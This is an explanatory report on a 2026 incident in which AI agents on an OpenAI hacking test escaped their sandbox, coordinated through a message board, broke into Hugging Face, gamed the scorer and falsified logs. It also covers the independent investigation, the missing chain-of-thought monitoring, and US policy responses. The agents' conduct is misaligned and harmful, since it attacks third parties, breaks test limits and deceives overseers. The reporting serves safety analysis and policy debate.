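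Agents had been misusing that service for two months, while OpenAI was training the research model. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Agents on other tasks found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet.

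OpenAI's staff saw signs of this at least three times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic took the service offline, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

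OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or realise how much the communication between agents mattered. But its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the main failure seems to have been in passing the information on. The rebuild erased the agents' messages but could not undo what the research model had learned in training.

### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

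Agents regained internet access early on 8 July and had a new message board running by that afternoon. On 9 July, one agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, and agents later used it to reach Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others.

Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems, the live computers that run its platform, on 11 July. They first obtained private data and credentials, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Many of the test runs then stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out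 the remaining agents on 13 July.

By then, agents had run code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and had taken full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

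The agents did little damage given how much access they had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* says the affected customer-facing data was limited to five datasets, which contained solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but none of its changes went into production.

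The agents also used one account on each of four other online services, according to a 28 July update to OpenAI's (2026) first statement on the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, in activity separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Some of the agents ran on a third model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release.

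### What the 17,600 figure counts

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "more than 17,000 recorded events", a figure Axios repeated in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's fuller timeline, published on 27 July, listed about 17,600 attacker actions in about 6,280 clusters, as quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Reports of 17,000 "cyberattacks" are based on a misreading of this figure. There was one intrusion, and the figure is the number of individual steps that Hugging Face could recover from the agents' logs.

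Many of those steps took place before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems at all. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these add up to 17,613 actions. More than a quarter took place on 9 and 10 July, before the break-in. Thousands of the total were failed attempts. The figure helps show how fast and persistent the agents were, and how much work it took to reconstruct what they did, but it is a poor measure of harm. It also leaves out any actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

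### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, that it did not know which model the agents used, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the break-in. When its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

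OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It learned what had happened after an alert about its internal systems on 19 July. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), a software developer who compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, calls this his favourite detail.

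OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Its statement said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the 19 July alert but flattering to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out six days earlier and told the public three days earlier. The statement also attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like an upcoming product. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype and said it had deactivated and encrypted it.

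### Why it happened, according to OpenAI

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task properly. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. If the scoring has a loophole, training can reward agents for exploiting it. In one case OpenAI found afterwards, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received the reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for such loopholes more and more often during one of the training runs used to develop the research model.

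The agents' persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and it gave some agents in the test far more computing effort than its public products allow. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

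ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but OpenAI's models had never solved only 22% of the tasks. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks by cheating, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag.

The agents did not know that OpenAI had not installed this check. Within hours of setting up the board in July, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to get around the check they expected, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

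OpenAI also blames the reduced safeguards. In later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its public products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was also not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

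The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse than the missing filters. A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack, but someone can still watch it. OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring also deserves some caution, because the company improved the system after studying this incident. An alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the staff on call did not do so on 27 June.

### The METR and Redwood Research report

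OpenAI also let outside investigators spend six days at its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's findings. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

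The incident was much larger and more organised than OpenAI's July statement had suggested. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes having expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several started by a single parent agent. Instead, agents on unrelated tasks divided up the work and gave each other assignments. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might produce information for the others. Coordination often broke down, and agents got in each other's way.

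OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to find the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts; an agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

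Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries, although all those investigators found were small and obvious tests. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. One of the most serious exceptions was a misleading description that an agent attached to a malicious code change at Hugging Face. The rarity of such cases is some reassurance about motive, but a falsified record can mislead a human reader just as easily as a scorer.

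OpenAI chose the dates covered by *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The investigators say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They also say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the text.

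The objection has some force, although the findings are unflattering to OpenAI. The method may be a bigger weakness. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The broad picture of a shared board and a mass attack seems reliable, since it also appears in OpenAI's account and fits Hugging Face's logs. The more detailed claims about motive are less certain. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

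### Were the agents "rogue"?

The agents clearly were, in the press's usual sense of the word. The word can also suggest a machine that has turned against its makers and formed its own aims, which is much further from what happened. The agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. Willison called the episode an "accidental cyberattack" the day after Hugging Face published its timeline.

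Still, the test's instructions limited agents to the specified vulnerability, so other methods were against the rules. Some agents recognised this in their reasoning. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized," then noted that it might yield the solution. Another paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Others refused, including one that described the break-in as "clearly unethical". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

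In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar treats the incident as a systems problem more than a problem with the models' aims. He objects to dramatic, human-like descriptions of the agents and would prefer the dry style of a crash investigation. He has a point about the language, and better isolation or a prompt response in June might well have prevented the intrusion. But a systems explanation does not account for agents that identified a limit and then crossed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published in September, says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later understood that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning ones that conflicted with what their developer wanted.

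Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to accept what the incident implied, which is the opposite of Haldar's complaint. It cites safety experts who thought OpenAI's models had now reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. In June, the company had said that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that level.

Calling the agents rogue can also draw attention away from the company that built and trained them and turned off the safeguards. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's July statement was a public relations announcement first and an admission second. He also said the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because the offence requires someone to break in knowingly and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

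### Promised changes and calls for disclosure

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has promised changes in three main areas:

- Tests that run code written by a model will take place in more isolated sandboxes, with several independent barriers between them and the internet.
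- Chain-of-thought monitoring is now compulsory for training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- Training will reward agents for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, and will teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

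OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. But these are OpenAI's promises about its own laboratories, and outsiders have little means of checking them. Researchers also told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

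The details took more than a month to come out. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company promised a technical report the next day but didn't say when it would be published. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* says he also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. When Trump spoke about controls on 29 July, the public had Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's brief statements, but not the number of agents or OpenAI's full account of the warnings in May and June.

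OpenAI had reasons to wait, since it was still finding affected accounts and needed time to report unknown software flaws before attackers learned of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's August report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning and none of the employees'. The blog post published alongside the report quotes the agents at some length, so the employees' reasoning is the more serious omission. The report does not explain why the staff on call thought on 27 June that the run could continue.

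METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not run the research model, which the company had locked away.

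## 29 July 2026: what Trump said about controls

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was monitoring the situation. Kratsios had also been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of the House proposed two bills in response the same day. Monitoring did not commit the White House to any action, but it meant that a senior official there knew about the incident six days before a reporter asked Trump about it.

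### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On Tuesday 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short petition to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Progress might then outrun people's ability to "understand or control the resulting systems". Society may need "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight to catch up. But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field. The signers therefore ask Washington to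 support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for doing so. They don't say what the tools would be, but one would presumably be a way to check that a rival had slowed down.

Some coverage made the petition sound more drastic than it was. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. The petition asks for the ability to slow development, which someone could support while hoping never to use it. Fortune (2026) more accurately described tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". Some signers did want to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment published with the petition that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

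Many of the signers were senior, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

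It is easy for a company to endorse a letter asking someone else to act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. The companies' defence is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. If that is right, asking a government to coordinate them is sensible, but the dilemma doesn't explain why they couldn't begin the design work.

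The petition was also somewhat at odds with another campaign. Executives from most of the big American technology companies had recently signed statements supporting open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A developer can consistently support both campaigns if it publishes the weights only of models well behind the frontier. Anthropic had not signed the open-weights letter that Willison discusses. It published its own position three days later, warning that criminals could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

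The petition's statement does not mention the Hugging Face incident. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, came closest in her personal comment. She cited ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents had been taking, as evidence that agents can now exploit flaws in real software. The July intrusion was a failure to contain and monitor a test. The petition is about the pace of AI research, so a government could grant the whole request without making any company's sandbox more secure.

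### The exchange in the Oval Office

Trump took reporters' questions in the Oval Office on Wednesday 29 July. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the room, but Mitchell does not report him saying anything. The question about controls came from her outlet, the conservative news site the Daily Signal.

Trump said, "We're looking at controls," and added, "We're also making sure that we lead." He said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that China had "virtually no controls". He then said, "It's freewheeling a little bit," and that "we have to be careful in both ways". He did not want restrictions that would suddenly put America second. He said that whoever "wins with AI" was "going to win", because AI was bigger than the internet and "bigger than anything ever was". He also said that he knew many of the people involved and did not want to restrict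 them "from doing great work here".

The BBC's version, republished by Sri Lanka's The Morning as *Trump considering AI controls after OpenAI hacking incidents* (2026), opens with "We're looking at AI, we're looking at controls." The extra words make the answer sound more like thinking aloud, but they don't change what he said about controls.

Only that opening suggests any new government action. The next part, about leading, adds a second aim. Trump came closest to explaining how he would weigh the two when he said "careful in both ways". He seems to have meant that the government could do too little or too much.

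His remark about China works as an argument against AI controls, because any American rule looks like a handicap if the main rival has almost none. That argument depends on whether China really has so few rules.

The published quotations don't settle what Trump was calling "freewheeling". The BBC puts the word straight after his sentence about China, so the natural reading is that he meant China. In Mitchell's fuller version, he goes on to say that "we" therefore have to be careful in both directions, which follows more easily if he meant AI development in general. In that case, he was conceding that American developers were under loose control too.

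"I know many of these people" is a personal reason, separate from security and China. Trump had spoken to several of them in May, just before he called off the signing of his own AI order. Huang also had a commercial interest, because developers train their models on Nvidia's chips and a slowdown could reduce its sales. Knowing the people in an industry can help a president judge whom to trust, but OpenAI's managers had not meant to attack anyone in July, so their good intentions were not really the issue.

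### What the remark committed him to

Trump did not name a type of control, an agency or a date. He did not say whether companies could refuse the controls, or whether they would apply to a model's release, training or testing. "Looking at controls" could describe a licensing plan or a single meeting. Neither Mitchell nor the BBC quotes him criticising OpenAI or suggesting it be penalised.

His government's voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 was due on 1 August, three days later. Mitchell mentions the deadline in her article, but Trump does not refer to it in the answer she quotes. The framework would have been the easiest example to give, although it is a control only in a loose sense because any developer can ignore it.

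The remark didn't rule out controls either. In Mitchell's account, Trump said three times that he did not want to restrict developers, which shows reluctance but is not a promise. There is reason to be careful with such statements, because the June export order against Anthropic came only ten days after he had signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing.

### How the press framed it

The more cautious headlines stayed close to Trump's words. *Trump says he's looking at AI controls after OpenAI rogue agent* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) simply reports the remark. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, Fox Business, 2026) represents his whole answer more fairly because it includes his reservation about China. "Tighter" is an inference, but a small one, since a break-in is a reason to tighten controls.

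Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) has the least accurate headline, because Trump used the word "restrict" for what he did not want to do. The article's text is more accurate, reporting that he had "floated the possibility of further controls". Semafor also connects the remark with the petition, which it treats as part of "calls for a pause", and with an MIT survey of 272 experts. They thought that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than the million deaths that also counted. Semafor does not report that Trump had either the survey or the petition in mind.

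According to the BBC, Trump said his administration was considering "asserting more power" over AI tools, which marked "a change of tone" from its hands-off approach. The first phrase is stronger than anything he is quoted as saying. The second is partly right, because Trump had rarely spoken of controls on American AI as something he might want. But the administration had already departed from the hands-off approach in practice before he made the remark, since the same BBC article notes that the government had intervened against Anthropic.

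Trump had made most of the other points in his answer before. When he signed the order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said that there was "only going to be one winner", that America was "winning by a lot", and that China did not make its companies seek approvals, according to Rev's transcript, *AI Executive Order*. On 30 April 2026, at a signing about retirement accounts, he said, "We're leading China by quite a bit," according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats. The first sentence of the July answer made the headlines because it was new, but readers who saw only the headlines missed his usual case against regulation in the rest of the answer.

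The number of articles can also make it seem that more reporters confirmed the quotation than actually did. The Jakarta Post credits its story only to "Agencies", but the source was almost certainly Reuters. About ten hours earlier, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) had published a summary that names Reuters and contains the same material, including the question about the rogue agent, Trump's reply and Altman's visit to the Senate. Mitchell also credits Reuters with contributing to her article, although her own outlet asked the question. The small differences between her version and the BBC's suggest that at least two newsrooms worked from the exchange itself. Nobody seems to have disputed the words, so the problem is mainly emphasis.

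### Altman at the Senate

Altman was in Washington that Wednesday to talk to senators about OpenAI's upcoming models. He met Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted, both Ohio Republicans, according to ifeng's summary of the Reuters story, and was also due to see Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Warner was likely to be harder to win over, since before OpenAI's admission he had proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. Afterwards, he spoke to OpenAI employees and said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed.

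Altman told reporters that he and the senators had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus of the meetings. He added that OpenAI had been "engaged in a lot of meetings about what's happening there". A reporter asked whether the company's tools had breached any other systems. Altman replied, "I mean, there could be yeah."

That was a candid answer, and it probably deserved more attention than it got. More than two weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, the head of OpenAI, which built them, could not say how far they had gone. A general duty to report such incidents might not have produced a better answer that day, since OpenAI could not report what it had not yet found. But it would have required the company to tell an authority what it did know, by deadlines the company did not set.

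Altman also said he had spoken to White House officials about slowing AI development. "We've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable," he said, and described this as in everyone's interest. Axios does not report how the officials replied.

### A policy signal or an improvised answer

There were reasons at the time to take Trump's remark as a sign of policy. Kratsios had been following the incident for nearly a week. Altman had talked to the White House about pacing, and with OpenAI and Anthropic both backing the petition, Trump could have presented some kind of control as an industry request. His administration had also acted against a developer in June when it saw a threat to national security. The "we" in "we're looking at controls" may therefore have referred to real work, even if Trump had no particular measure in mind.

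The evidence that he was improvising comes more directly from the remark itself. He was answering a reporter's question and gave no details. He immediately qualified his first sentence, then returned to themes he had been repeating for months. The BBC asked the White House for comment, but its report does not include a reply. Trump's record also suggests he was improvising, since he had signed even the voluntary review order only after officials weakened it.

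The controls his officials promoted most actively that week targeted foreign technology. Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi 3 model with information stolen from Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese AI firms could face sanctions for that kind of conduct. China has consistently rejected such accusations. The Federal Communications Commission also banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. None of this applied to what an American developer did in its own test environment.

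The remark looks unscripted and was probably true in a weak sense, since officials were working on AI security and Trump knew enough about it to say so. But neither his comments nor anything the White House had published by then showed that he had decided to require anything of OpenAI or its competitors. A reader on 30 July had good reason to expect the voluntary framework that weekend, but much less reason to expect a new rule.

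## The bills in Congress: shutdown orders and outside audits

Six days before Trump said he was looking at AI controls, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would impose them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, and it includes its own shutdown power. Neither had become law by early December.

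### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July. The press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as a response to the Hugging Face incident. But the published text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, so the sponsors were already writing the bill when the incident gave them a good argument for it.

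The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Homeland Security would revise these definitions, including the dollar thresholds, within 90 days and then every year.

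The department, acting through CISA's director, would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a model from running;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the model down altogether.

The press release also lists the ability to throttle, or slow, a model as a requirement. But under the bill's text, the department need only consider requiring it, along with other gentler steps such as disabling a single capability or moving users to an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which could easily happen if a power company had built a model into its operations.

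The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
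- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights without permission.

The company must also report any such incident within 15 days of learning about it. Only the second kind of incident requires harm. Read literally, the third could cover a coding agent that hides a failed step from a monitor, so companies might have to file many reports about trivial events. The shutdown order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over something minor.

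None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving so that they can fix the problem, and having to report every success might discourage them from looking. The text leaves open whether a test is still "structured" after the agents have left the sandbox.

A company that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

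Lieu's office says the bill also deals with a problem from June, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. This is doubtful, because a shutdown order requires that an incident has already happened, and the Amazon researchers had only shown what a user could get Fable 5 to do.

### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Reuters reported that six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits and a new Commerce Department post to oversee AI security. Reuters did not name the bill, but the details match the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte of California introduced with Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* also dates the bill to 23 July.

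The proposal for outside audits also predates the incident. In early June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require large developers to hire certified "independent verification organizations", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any later fine-tuning. Developers' duties increase with their size, which the bill measures over the previous three years:

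| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessment, with reports at least every six months |

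The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own plan. The auditor does not need a licence, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A licensed auditor has to judge whether a very large developer's plan and safeguards are good enough. Its assessment also covers models the developer uses only in-house.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An auditor would therefore have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research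 against a small chance of disaster, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about the same model.

If a developer failed an assessment, the auditor would send its findings and recommended corrections to the developer and Commerce at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the auditor another seven to judge whether it was adequate. Refusing access, skipping these steps or misrepresenting the facts could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for failing and would not automatically require the developer to withdraw its model, but Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

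If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on current facts. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

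This emergency power would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it much harder to repeat what Commerce did in June, though an administration could still try to justify an export order on other grounds, such as foreign espionage. The clause also overrides other laws that do not expressly refer to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no power to act on a danger under Commerce's authority.

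### Copied weights

A shutdown order works on models that a company runs on its own servers, but not on copies that others have downloaded or stolen.

The Kill Switch Act only partly deals with this. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers make their weights available when it revises the definitions. The bill could cover a large cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model, so an order might remove the model from the most convenient commercial services. But a developer that published weights and sold no access to them would seem to fall outside the bill.

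As written, the FRONTIER Act goes further. An emergency order would apply to modified versions of a model and, unless the order excluded them, to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them. Because the bill counts letting others copy a model as deployment, the secretary could also stop a developer from publishing weights. A user with no ties to the developer who already had a copy would be much harder to reach, especially abroad.

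Lieu replied in August that closed models, whose weights stay with their developers, were the ones already breaking into other companies' systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch (2026)*, an opinion article published that month, cites three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies during tests. A switch that reaches only closed models would still be useful if those were the most capable ones, but less so if a dangerous model could copy itself elsewhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, one of the bill's supporters, says that models in controlled tests have tried to do this to avoid being shut down. This is a good reason to build the switch early and not to depend on it alone.

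### Who would control the switch

Both bills would give the power to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A president could therefore press for an order against a company he disliked, or threaten the company with one to get something else from it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the unexplained order in June make this concern plausible.

The Kill Switch Act is more open to this kind of abuse because its definition of loss of control is broad, its orders do not expire, and the secretary who issues an order also decides the first appeal. But the secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered, and the company can go to court without waiting for the secretary's decision on the appeal. The process Commerce used in June had neither safeguard.

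The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards. A company could apply for a hearing, which must take place within 30 days and at which Commerce must prove its case. The secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, and must notify Congress within three days of issuing one. But courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce could therefore use a provisional order to impose a shutdown as long as Fable 5's, and lift it before a judge had considered whether the facts justified the order.

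Supporters think the greater danger is having no reliable shutdown switch. The press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have one. As the release describes it, the question was about companies' ability to shut down their models, which is less contentious than letting the government order a shutdown.

### The cost and quality of audits

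Some in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its rules on sharing data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Audits take up the time of the people who understand a model best, and any outsider with access to a developer's records could leak them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules on auditors and remove trade secrets from published reports, which reduces the risk of leaks but not the time audits take.

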